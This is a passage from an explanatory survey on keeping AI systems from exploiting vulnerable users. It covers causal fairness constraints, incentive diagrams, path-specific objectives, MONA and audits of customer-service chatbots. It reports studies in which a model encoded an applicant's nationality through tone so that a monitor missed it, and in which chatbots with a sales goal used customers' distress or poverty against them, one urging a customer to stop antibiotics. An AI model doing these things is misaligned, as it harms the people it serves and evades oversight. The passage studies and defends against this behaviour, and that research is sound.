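No data can directly reveal this probability, because nobody receives both decisions. But it has an upper limit that can be estimated. If *q*₀ is the share of people who would receive a favorable decision at the baseline value of the attribute, and *q*₁ the share who would receive one with the attribute changed along the forbidden routes, the probability is at most

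2[*q*₁(1 − *q*₀) + *q*₀(1 − *q*₁)].

Chikahara and colleagues add a penalty to training that pushes this limit toward zero. In simulated data, the method kept all their measures of unfairness close to zero. Constraining only the average effect left large effects on individuals. Chiappa and Gillam's method did too, because the data violated its assumptions about how background factors combine.

The limit is zero only if *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 0 or both 1, meaning everyone receives the same decision. A policy that showed the offer to a random 10% of users would have a limit of 36%, even though depression had no influence on it. Under a strict penalty, the shopping app would have to show the offer to almost nobody or almost everybody. That would protect depressed users but also rule out harmless personalization.

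The accuracy figures fit this interpretation. The table gives each method's accuracy in its original paper and in Chikahara and colleagues' comparison, which also included German Credit, a data set of loan applicants.

| Method | Adult, original paper | Adult, comparison | German Credit, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 82% to 83% | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| Constrain the average effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | 72% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
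| Correct the features (Chiappa and Gillam) | 79.4% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| Limit individual effects (Chikahara and colleagues) | 75.2% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Delete features on forbidden routes | Not applicable | 74.7% | 73.0% |

On the Adult dataset, limiting individual effects gave an accuracy only slightly above the 74% that Chiappa and Gillam considered uninformative. The other two methods swap ranks between the original papers and the comparison, so model choice and training details matter as much as the type of constraint.

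### Recommendations with hidden tastes

Recommender systems are harder to constrain because the variables along the causal paths are often unrecorded tastes. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the example of a shop that recommends chopsticks to East Asian customers. They consider this a reasonable effect of race through culture, but they don't consider recommendations based on racial stereotypes reasonable. Making recommendations independent of race would remove both.

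One recommender system infers two hidden descriptions of each user from the items the user has chosen. The first is meant to capture fair influences of the sensitive attributes along with the user's other interests, and the second the unfair influences. The system learns to tell them apart using items that some users have reported as unfair recommendations, and it recommends items using only the fair description. An adversary, trained to predict the unfair description from the fair one, discourages leaks between them.

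Zhu and colleagues report that the system was effective in tests on two partly simulated data sets and on job recommendations from LinkedIn. The LinkedIn data had no reports of unfairness, so they used dismissed job ads instead. To protect users' privacy, they replaced the original records with artificial ones generated by a model trained on the originals. They measured fairness by how often the top ten recommendations included an item from the user's unfair list.

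That measure would work poorly for the late-night offer. People dismiss recommendations that annoy or offend them, but a depressed user who finds the offer tempting may accept it. The system would then have no sign that the recommendation was unfair, and might learn to treat the user's night-time spending as a legitimate taste. The measure also needs the sensitive attribute as an input, so the app would again have to record or estimate depression.

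### Effects that no experiment can measure

All these methods assume that the forbidden effect can be calculated or at least bounded. A hidden common cause can make this impossible with ordinary data. For example, an unrecorded family crisis might lead someone both to search for support and to spend more.

Even perfect experiments would leave some path-specific effects unknown when a forbidden route and a permitted one pass through the same variable before separating. Suppose 60% of people would sleep badly if depressed and 15% if not, and half of those who sleep badly search for help. An app shows an offer to people who sleep badly, unless they have searched for help. The operator forbids the route from depression through poor sleep directly to the offer, but permits the route through poor sleep and then a search, because a search stops the offer.

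To isolate the forbidden effect, we have to imagine people who sleep as they would if depressed but search as they would if they had slept like healthy people. The answer depends on how many people would sleep badly whether or not they were depressed, and, as with the overlap in the night-time rule, no data can show this number.

| | Everyone who would sleep badly when healthy also would when depressed | Nobody would sleep badly in both conditions |
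|---|---|---|
| Offers if nobody is depressed | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Offers if everyone is depressed | 30% | 30% |
| Offers if depression acts only along the forbidden route | 52.5% | 60% |
| Forbidden effect | 45 points | 52.5 points |

An experimenter who could randomly assign depression, poor sleep and searching would get the same results in both cases. Researchers call a variable like poor sleep a recanting witness because the calculation must treat the person as depressed along one route through it and as not depressed along the other. The problem disappears if each route just adds to the score, as in the linear example, because the average then doesn't depend on how the two conditions overlap. It also disappears if the operator forbids both routes or permits both.

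Some causal graphs let researchers calculate the effect along a particular path. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied whether race affects ventilator use through pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. They could calculate this effect only by assuming particular causal relations between the oxygen readings and patients' other measurements. They found a minimal effect on how many patients were ventilated and a more pronounced one on how long ventilation lasted in two large hospital data sets.

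### Using bounds instead

When an effect cannot be calculated, Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses: measure the hidden common cause, constrain a larger set of routes whose combined effect can be calculated, or use bounds. A larger set helps only if all its routes push the decision in the same direction. They don't in the sleep example, where searching for help cancels some of the offers, so the combined effect is 22.5 points, half the smallest possible forbidden effect. A system could therefore satisfy a constraint on the combined effect while the forbidden route remained strong.

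Nabi and Shpitser also reject a proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be calculated. They call this "redefining success" because the influences those arrows represent are still present in the real process.

Using bounds leaves the original graph unchanged. According to the 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Wu and colleagues developed such bounds for path-specific fairness. In the sleep example, the bounds are 45 and 52.5 points, close enough together to show that the rule breaks any reasonable limit.

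In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) developed bounds for the share of people whom an intervention harms along a particular causal path. The method suits studying how an app affects a vulnerability such as depression, because the app can randomize its offers even though nobody can randomize depression. An analyst could ask how many people the offers make more depressed through debt, and how many in other ways.

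The shares of people harmed along different causal paths need not add up to the share harmed overall. In one of the paper's examples, one path harms half the population and helps the other half, while a second path has equal and opposite effects. Each path harms half the population, but the intervention leaves nobody worse off overall.

The bounds can be wide. In one simulation, an intervention harmed 22.3% of people through an intermediate variable, but even perfect knowledge of the relevant distributions would only have narrowed the figure to between 17.7% and 79.7%.

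Yan and colleagues also analyzed Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families housing vouchers to move to less deprived neighborhoods. The program improved adults' mental health on average, but Yan and colleagues estimated that it worsened mental health for at least 27% of participants by routes other than neighborhood poverty. Their bounds on the share harmed through neighborhood poverty were too wide to be informative. The program assigned vouchers at random but not neighborhoods, so these results assume that no unrecorded factor affected both where people lived and how distressed they were.

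### Missing arrows

A path constraint covers only the causal paths included in the graph. Suppose depression also raises users' reply time to messages by 0.5, but the graph omits this effect. After the constraint removes the 0.40 effect through night-time use, training could restore an effect of the same size by putting a weight of 0.8 on reply time. An audit based on the graph would still report a forbidden effect of zero. If messages to depressed users earn more, the training objective favors this weight.

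In Williams and colleagues' experiment with favorite colors, nobody would have drawn a causal arrow from gullibility to liking red. The arrow would have been wrong, because the researchers wrote both traits into the users' profiles. The profile was a shared cause, so a path constraint on the effects of gullibility would have let the model use color even if the causal graph had been perfect. The missing commute would escape the constraint in the same way.

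The skeptic's default offers some protection against arrows missing from the causal graph. If the app may use only approved features, an unexamined feature like reply time cannot enter the score. But this rule excludes most behavioral data, and someone could still approve a feature by mistake.

### Who decides which routes to permit

The data cannot determine which causal paths are acceptable. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says the choice depends on ethical standards and context. Nabi and Shpitser, who treat human intuition as the "gold standard", give the example of a fitness test. An employer may reasonably use one to hire construction workers even if it favors men, but using it to hire accountants would be discriminatory, even though the causal path from gender through the test to hiring is the same.

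In Zhu and colleagues' system, users' complaints help determine what counts as unfair, while researchers or domain experts decide this in most of the other work. A company that drew its own causal graph would have a financial interest in permitting profitable paths, so an outside body would need to review its choices.

Approving a feature for one purpose can allow its use for another. The operator of the contact score lets searches for support count toward it because they show that someone wants help. But the score also determines how many spending offers a user receives. An optimizer that can no longer act through night-time use could raise the weight on searches from 0.3 to 0.97 and restore the original total effect of 0.58. Someone would then receive more spending offers because they had looked for help with depression. A permission should therefore specify both the feature and the decision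 it may influence, which means using separate scores for offers and support.

Path constraints can also preserve help for users. Nabi and Shpitser propose representing affirmative action as a minimum effect along chosen paths. An operator could likewise require depression to raise the support score by at least 0.18 through searches, so that training could not remove the helpline when showing it earned no reward.

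### Testing how much the graph matters

Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong. If depression could raise night-time use by between 0.6 and 1.0, rather than exactly 0.8, the forbidden effect is between 0.30 and 0.50. Subtracting 0.40 could therefore leave an error of up to 0.10 in either direction. An operator who tolerated a remaining effect of only 0.05 would need a more precise estimate before using the correction.

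The same reasoning applies to arrows missing from the causal graph. Suppose the score includes three features that nobody has connected to depression, each with a weight of 0.2. If depression raised all three by more than about 0.08, the remaining effect would exceed 0.05. An expert can judge whether effects that small are plausible, even without knowing whether they exist. Rho and colleagues' procedure is the closest tool for handling uncertainty about the whole graph, but it covers only the recorded variables it is given, though it considers many candidate graphs.

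Sensitivity analysis usually assumes that errors in a model are accidental, but an optimizer can make them larger. After the analysis, further training could move the weight to whichever of the three features depression affects most. One precaution is to limit the combined weight of all unapproved features. If depression raises none of them by more than 1 unit, a limit of 0.05 on their combined weight keeps the hidden effect within 0.05, however training distributes that weight. This works for a simple weighted score. In a neural network, no single weight shows how much a feature matters, so the operator would have to remeasure the score's response to each feature after every round of training.

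## Training objectives that ignore gains made through the user's state

If developers only constrain the app's decisions, depressed users still bring in more reward, so training favors exploiting any gap in the constraint. Developers could instead change the reward so that the app gains nothing from a user's depression. Training would then not favor finding depressed users or making more people depressed, whatever data the app had.

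### Incentives to respond and to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyze what a reward encourages. These are causal graphs that also have decision nodes, where a policy chooses actions based on what it observes, and utility nodes, whose values make up the system's score (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). In the shopping app's diagram, the offer is a decision node and each night's reward is a utility node. Arrows into the offer show what the app can observe when it decides.

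A variable has a response incentive if every policy that earns the highest expected reward responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. To check a diagram for this, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from any observation that adds nothing useful for predicting the reward. A response incentive is possible if a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision, and otherwise impossible whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

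In their example, a university predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, while gender has no effect on grades. The best predictor therefore responds to race, even though race isn't one of its inputs, and has no need to respond to gender.

A theorem connects response incentives to counterfactual fairness. In a diagram with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If every optimal policy responds to the attribute, each of them would have given someone a different decision if that person's attribute had been different, which counterfactual fairness forbids. If some optimal policy doesn't respond to the attribute, that policy is both fair and optimal.

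When the app has only the night-time record, its only optimal policy is to show the offer to the 195 users active after 2 a.m. Depression affects who is active at that hour, so it has a response incentive. Any counterfactually fair policy would earn less than 45. If the app instead has only the record of who has lost a job, no directed path leads from depression to the offer, so depression has no response incentive. The app still earns 40 by targeting people likely to be depressed.

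The other incentive concerns what the system can change. A variable *X* has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some action *d* makes

*E*[*U*(*X*[*d*]) | observations] ≠ *E*[*U* | observations].

Here *U* is the total reward, and *U*(*X*[*d*]) is what that reward would be if *X* alone took the value it would have after action *d*. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the reward.

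Tonight's offer cannot change whether the user is already depressed, so the app has no control incentive over tonight's depression. It can have a control incentive over next month's depression, because the offer affects that depression, which in turn affects next month's reward. A control incentive on depression therefore corresponds to influencing the vulnerability, while a response incentive corresponds to using it.

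Everitt and colleagues also describe a recommender that gets more clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme and so more predictable. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's original preferences, so that it would get no reward for changing the user's opinions. They suggest training this model on posts offered one at a time, before earlier posts have had any effect, so that it predicts what the user would originally have clicked.

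These diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and an analyst has to know which arrows to draw.

### Replacing the delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the frozen model. It divides the system's surroundings into ordinary state, which the system may use to earn reward, and delicate state, which it should not change for that purpose. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and if deliberate action can easily damage it. Political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which opinions its software should promote. Depression is easier to judge, because nearly everyone would rather be well, but an app could hardly measure it reliably enough to be rewarded for improving it.

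The method scores each action by the reward it would earn if it had no effect on the delicate state. Let *a* be the action under consideration, *π* the policy for later actions, *ā* a default action such as showing nothing, and *Z*[*ā*] the values the delicate state would take after the default. The path-specific objective is, apart from a constant,

*U*(*a*, *π*, *Z*[*ā*]).

Ordinary training uses *Z*[*a*], the delicate state that results from the action itself.

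Suppose showing an offer to a well user has an immediate reward of −1 for the app and a 5% chance of setting off a ten-night depressive episode worth 30. Under ordinary training, the offer scores −1 + 0.05 × 30 = 0.5, so training favors showing it. The path-specific objective calculates the score as if the user stayed well, so the offer scores −1.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

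- **Baseline policy:** simulate how it would develop under a policy people trust, such as never showing the offer.
- **Baseline dynamics:** apply a rule for how it usually changes, such as typical recovery rates from depression.
- **Fixed state:** hold it at its current value.

They consider the baseline policy the most principled choice and see the other two options as useful approximations. With any of the three, the substituted values must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly, or the system will again have an incentive to control the user's state.

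Removing a system's incentive to influence people can also remove its incentive to help them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives, which here ignored the trained player's effect on the other player's decision, in two small games where one player can mislead the other. In the first, a weak player can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack, and the objective made the trained player honest. In the second, the trained player could earn reward only by informing the other player, so it learned nothing under the same objective. Checking each new policy for deception and rejecting the deceptive ones produced the best honest policy in both games. But the check went through every possible situation, which would be impractical for a shopping app or chatbot.

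### The barging and recommendation experiments

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short route, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 and ends | Earns 1 and ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and ends |
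| Push the person | Person falls in the river; earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent, using the fixed-state method, calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

The researchers also tried an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short route, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this behavior desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in its surroundings without causing those changes for its own gain.

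As the researchers acknowledge, a penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked in this game. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty, and their second experiment simulated such a case. A recommender chose among 10 types of article for 10 types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommender earn reward by building loyalty.

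Across 100 runs, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The baseline policy, which recommended articles at random, did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and each version added less than 15% to the training time.

But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because seeing an article always increased interest in its topic. Accurate recommendations caused more, since they kept showing each user the same topics. An earlier method, which moved recommenders between groups of users during training, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

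### When the person is already in the river

An app trained with a path-specific objective would not make a user depressed in order to earn more, but it would profit from a user who is already depressed. The offer is worth 3 when the user's condition is held at its current value. It is also worth 3 under the other two methods, because the user would be depressed tonight even if the app did nothing.

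A stricter variant scores the reward as if the user were well. In the equation *R* = *O*(4*D* − 1), this means replacing *D* with 0, so the reward becomes −*O*. Making the offer then gives a reward of −1, whoever receives it.

| Condition used in the score | Offer to a depressed user | Offer to a well user, with a 5% chance of causing an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Actual condition | 3, or more if the offer prolongs the episode | 0.5 |
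| Current condition, held fixed | 3 | −1 |
| Condition expected without the offer | 3 | −1 |
| Well | −1 | −1 |

This variant is derived from the example, and Farquhar and colleagues did not test it in either of their experiments. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a list of proxies. Night-time activity, the missing commute and any combination of weak signals all stop being useful for targeting the offer, because they predicted reward from it only through depression. The app could still use the missing commute to recommend the budgeting tool, whose value does not depend on depression.

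This approach does require knowing how much the offer would earn from the same person if they were well. In the example that amount is always −1, but real users differ. Suppose well people who work nights welcome the offer, and it earns 1 from each of them. Of the 195 users active after 2 a.m., 60 are depressed. Suppose 10 of those 60 work nights, as do 80 of the other 135.

Estimating the as-if-well reward only from people known to be well can give the wrong result. Among the 135 well users, the offer earns 80 and loses 55, so the estimate would be positive and the app would show the offer to everyone active at that hour. But most of the depressed users are awake because of their illness and would not want the offer if they were well. Scored correctly, the offer earns 90 from the night workers and loses 105 on everyone else, so the app should not show it. In addition to reward records from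 well users, the developer needs a causal model of how depressed users would differ if they were well, and mental health labels for some users to build that model.

Even a correct score would not protect everyone. If 110 of the 195 worked nights, the offer would score 110 − 85 = 25 and all 195 would receive it. That includes the 60 who are depressed, even though the app would no longer be targeting them.

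The reward model must not be updated on later sales, or the extra revenue from depressed users would gradually raise its estimates. The rule should also apply only to commercial rewards. If the app scored the helpline number as if every user were well, showing it would count only as an annoyance and score −1 for everybody.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) contains the nearest published idea. It compares eight ways to score a system when people's preferences change, where the reward is the person's own evaluation of what the system does. One of the eight, "privileged reward", treats a single state of mind as the correct one and evaluates everything from that state. Someone has to choose that state, which is fairly easy for a person in a two-week episode of depression and much harder for a person who has been depressed since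 adolescence.

A privileged reward can also make people miserable. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. A system that scored everything by his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a user might enjoy a demanding exercise program when well but find it crushing while depressed.

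Holding a person's initial state fixed has a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot scored by those initial views would encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them. All eight objectives either encouraged undesirable influence or were so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing.

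### Simulators and side effects

Developers generally need a simulator to calculate a path-specific objective over more than one step. For example, an offer that leads to a purchase tonight lowers the user's bank balance, which affects both their purchases and their depression next month. The app is allowed to count those purchases, but not the effect of the depression on reward. The score therefore has to combine the balance the user would have after the offer with the depression they would have without it. As with a recanting witness, no experiment can put a real person in both conditions. A simulator can model both, but the results depend on assumptions about how the person would respond in each.

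The developer must also be able to observe or estimate the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues note that this can be hard for psychological states, and a simulator of users' depression would also be a tool for finding depressed users.

Their method also assumes that the delicate state is stable, so that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically under competing influences. They know of no general way to prove stability, and the delicate state in their own recommendation experiment was not stable.

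Depression is unlikely to be stable, because an app can prolong it even when training doesn't reward the app for doing so. Suppose each offer to a depressed user prolongs the episode by half a night on average. Ordinary training values the offer at 3 for tonight plus 1.5 for the extra half-night, while training that holds the user's condition fixed counts only the 3. The app shows the offer in both cases, so the user stays ill for just as long.

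An objective that ignores gains made through the user's condition also ignores losses that arise the same way. If a long episode made people close their accounts, ordinary training over a long enough period would penalize the offers for the lost revenue, but training with a path-specific objective would not.

### Penalties on preference shifts

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward but penalizes the changes a system causes in people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare users' preferences under a recommender with "safe shifts", changes they consider unlikely to be harmful. They use two rough versions of safe shifts, one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and one in which preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender.

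Let *r*(*u*) be how engaging a recommendation is for someone with preferences *u*. The system maximizes the average of

*r*(*u*ₜ) + *ν*₁*r*(*u*₀) + *ν*₂*r*(*u*ₜ, random),

where *u*ₜ is the user's actual preferences at time *t*, *u*₀ their initial ones, and the last term uses the preferences they would have after random recommendations. The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set how much the safe shifts count. A recommendation that appeals only to the person the system has turned the user into scores badly on the last two terms.

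The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when their preferences moved into certain regions, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences there. They gave all three terms equal weight. In the last column below, the recommender trained on a neural-network simulator, which had learned from 7,500 records of earlier users' choices without access to their true preferences.

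| Preferences used to score recommendations | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalty made the recommendations far more acceptable by the users' original standards and reduced engagement by about 30%. The learned simulator worked nearly as well as access to the true users. But the researchers had to assume how preferences determine choices, and real users would probably be harder to model. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

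With equal weights, the penalty would weaken the incentive to cause depression but not remove it. An offer to a well user would score −3 tonight. If it set off an episode, each of the ten later offers would score 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, totaling 10. Trying to make someone depressed would raise the expected score only if the chance of success were above 30%, compared with one in thirty under ordinary training.

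The penalty would not protect users who are already depressed. Depression is both their initial condition and their natural one, so the offer would score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for them. It would score −3 for well users, so the app would still show it to anyone whose chance of depression was above 25%.

### Tests on language models

Developers can also limit influence by training a system to consider only immediate reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist gives a system a reward of -100 at first and 100 at every later step, so the total is positive only if training counts more than two steps. But short-term training can encourage clickbait, which brings immediate reward and loses users' trust later. It could encourage the late-night offer for the same reason, since the offer brings a reward of 3 from a depressed user the same night.

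In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested short-term training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Their method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be later, without seeing the outcome. They prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

In one of their tests, which concerned a proxy, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

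With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone without the monitor catching it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than an otherwise identical English applicant's, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. With MONA, it reached roughly the best accuracy possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance. The rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so training gave the model no incentive to encode nationality.

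A shopping app could use the same arrangement, with one model summarizing users and another choosing offers, as long as it did not reward the summarizer for sales. Training would then give the summarizer no incentive to encode a user's depression. But the summarizer might still report that a user was active at 2 a.m., and the second model could use that to increase sales.

The separation is also easy to undo. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker would do with each summary, the model went back to encoding nationality. They also say MONA cannot prevent single-step exploitation, such as flattering a user for approval.

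Penalizing changes in a user's state has worked for false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. The model was penalized according to how much less accurate the buyer's beliefs about the house were after the conversation than before. This reduced measured deception from 0.49 for a standard instruction-trained model to 0.11, while task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Supervised training on filtered dialogues kept task reward almost unchanged, at 0.52, but reduced deception only to 0.25.

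This penalty uses the facts about the house as a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the buyer's current state. It would not stop the late-night offer, though, because a truthful offer can still exploit someone's depression.

Two methods from 2026 come closer to scoring the reward as if the user were different. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) equalizes the expected reward across pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. Each of its roughly 2,500 pairs is labeled for whether that information should affect a correct answer, so the method doesn't have to suppress relevant differences. The method made models' answers more consistent without reducing their quality.

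For the late-night offer, the result would depend on which value replaced the two rewards. Averaging 3 and −1 would make the offer worth 1 with either kind of user, so the app would learn to show it to everyone. If the well user's −1 were used for both, the app would learn not to show the offer.

*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a similar idea while a model is answering. It shifts some of the model's internal values toward what they would be without pressure to give a particular answer, while still letting the model respond to real evidence. This worked in three model families and carried over to a test of sycophancy. The full method runs the model twice for each answer, and a version that runs it once loses some of the effect.

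No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on the ratings a vulnerable user would give if they were well. Researchers could test this directly with Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy users. A second copy of the model that plays the user could rate each reply under a profile without the gullibility or dependence, and that rating could replace the exploitable user's approval as the training reward.

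## Testing and limiting exploitation in deployed systems

Regulators and consumer groups usually cannot retrain or inspect a company's model, but they can compare how its app treats different people. This comparison doesn't require a list of proxies or a causal graph.

### The matched test

A system can treat vulnerable users differently for reasons other than a commercial goal. Depressed users, for example, might see more late-night offers only because they are awake to see them. A matched test therefore takes two users who are alike except for the vulnerability and compares how the system treats each of them with and without the commercial goal.

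Suppose the shopping app's operator runs two versions, one trained on sales and one that ignores them.

| Version of the app | Depressed users shown the offer | Other users shown the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sales | 20% | 10% |
| Trained on sales | 60% | 15% |
| Increase | 40 points | 5 points |

The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases, 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. In symbols,

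*τ* = (*e*[goal, vulnerable] − *e*[no goal, vulnerable]) − (*e*[goal, other] − *e*[no goal, other]),

where *e* is how often the system does the thing under test. Subtracting the version without the goal removes any difference that existed anyway. Subtracting the other users removes the general increase in selling.

The effect measures only targeting. If training on sales raised the rate by 50 points for everybody, *τ* would be zero, even though depressed users would receive many more offers they might regret accepting.

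### Chatbots with a hidden sales goal

Jiang and colleagues ran this test on 15 language models acting as customer-service assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, in 12 areas such as health, insurance and travel. For each decision, they first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one. The operator always wanted the other option promoted, so a model that promoted it was contradicting its own advice.

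Each customer message disclosed one of four situations or, in the matched control, stated the opposite. The operator's instructions came in five versions: no goal, a plainly stated goal, a goal the assistant had to hide, a goal described as company policy, and a goal worth 100 points for each success. The last version also told the assistant to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The researchers collected two replies for every combination, 619,600 in total. Two other language models labeled the replies, and their shared label matched the human label 96% of the time on a sample where two human annotators agreed.

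Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to promote it. The nine open-source models promoted the goal option in 13.9% of replies with no goal, 54.1% with a stated goal, and 69.3% with points for success. The table gives the targeting effects for these nine models in percentage points.

| Customer's situation | Matched control | Stated goal | Hidden goal | Points for success |
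|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and unable to think straight | Calm | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Very short of money | Money not an issue | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Doesn't understand the subject | Knows it in some detail | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Has nobody to talk to | Has family and friends | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

With a stated goal, the 95% confidence intervals were 5.2 to 8.2 points for distress and 8.3 to 12.4 points for financial strain. The six closed-source models had similar averages, 8.7 points for distress and 9.0 for financial strain. Telling the open-source models to hide the goal removed the effect for distress but not for financial strain.

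Customers in the control group also disclosed something about themselves, and the sales goal led models to use those customers' knowledge more often to persuade them. The negative figures therefore do not mean that the models protected customers who knew little.

The models used distress mainly to sell costlier or faster options, where the effect was 14.5 points. They used money worries most when trying to talk the customer out of a protection, where the effect was 12.7 points. One Gemini model was told to get a customer who worked as a waiter to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four. It called the remaining pills an expensive precaution and urged the customer to save the money.

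Two GPT models showed no significant positive targeting. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini promoted a stated goal in 31.3% of replies, but its targeting effect for financial strain was −6.7 points. When a customer short of money asked about paying to choose seats on a 90-minute flight, it advised against the purchase it was supposed to sell. OpenAI's newer models did better in this respect than the older GPT-4.1 Mini, which behaved like the open-source models. Newer models were not always better, though, as the newest Gemini model had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain.

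These models exploited customers because of one sentence in their instructions, without any training on sales. The experiment used single English messages about invented situations and measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers then did. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful. This makes it plausible that such replies influence customers, though it does not show that distressed people are easier to sway.

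### Detecting exploitation in one conversation

An auditor who reads a customer's complaint has only one conversation and no matched control. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to separate replies that exploit a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. General-purpose models not trained for the task averaged at most 62%.

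Reading the customer's message helps a detector because the same reply can be exploitative in one conversation and harmless in another. Replacing the customer's disclosure with its opposite often changed the correct label, even though the reply stayed the same. In those cases, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also read the customer's message was 96% accurate.

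Detection was worst for the customers who most needed it. For the open-source models, the detector that read both texts missed 29% of exploitative replies to customers short of money, compared with 10% for the matched controls. This may be because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's money troubles.

The detectors also lost accuracy on vulnerabilities absent from their training. After training on three of the four situations, their AUC on the remaining one was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Leaving out a family of models reduced the AUC by only 0.014. The models tended to use a different tactic for each situation, offering anxious customers relief, presenting a cost as a saving to those short of money, and offering isolated customers someone to rely on. Depression was not among the four situations,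 so an auditor could not assume that these detectors would recognize attempts to exploit it.

Exploitative replies are also rarer in practice than in a balanced test. In a mixture where they made up 9.1% of replies, the detectors that read both texts found about 65% of them, and about 64% of the replies they flagged were exploitative. That is accurate enough to choose conversations for a person to review, but not to penalize a company automatically.

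Proving that an operator's goal had shaped a reply was harder still. When the goal was stated, detectors distinguished these replies from a model's spontaneous ones with an AUC of 0.94 on closed-source models they had not trained on. When the goal was hidden, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. Training on several kinds of instructions raised it to 0.84. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. A register would help with chatbots, but the shopping app's operator would register only the goal of maximizing sales.

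### Testing with proxies alone

Every customer in that experiment described their situation in words. Users of the shopping app disclose nothing, so a test of the app would have to vary the proxies for depression without mentioning depression itself.

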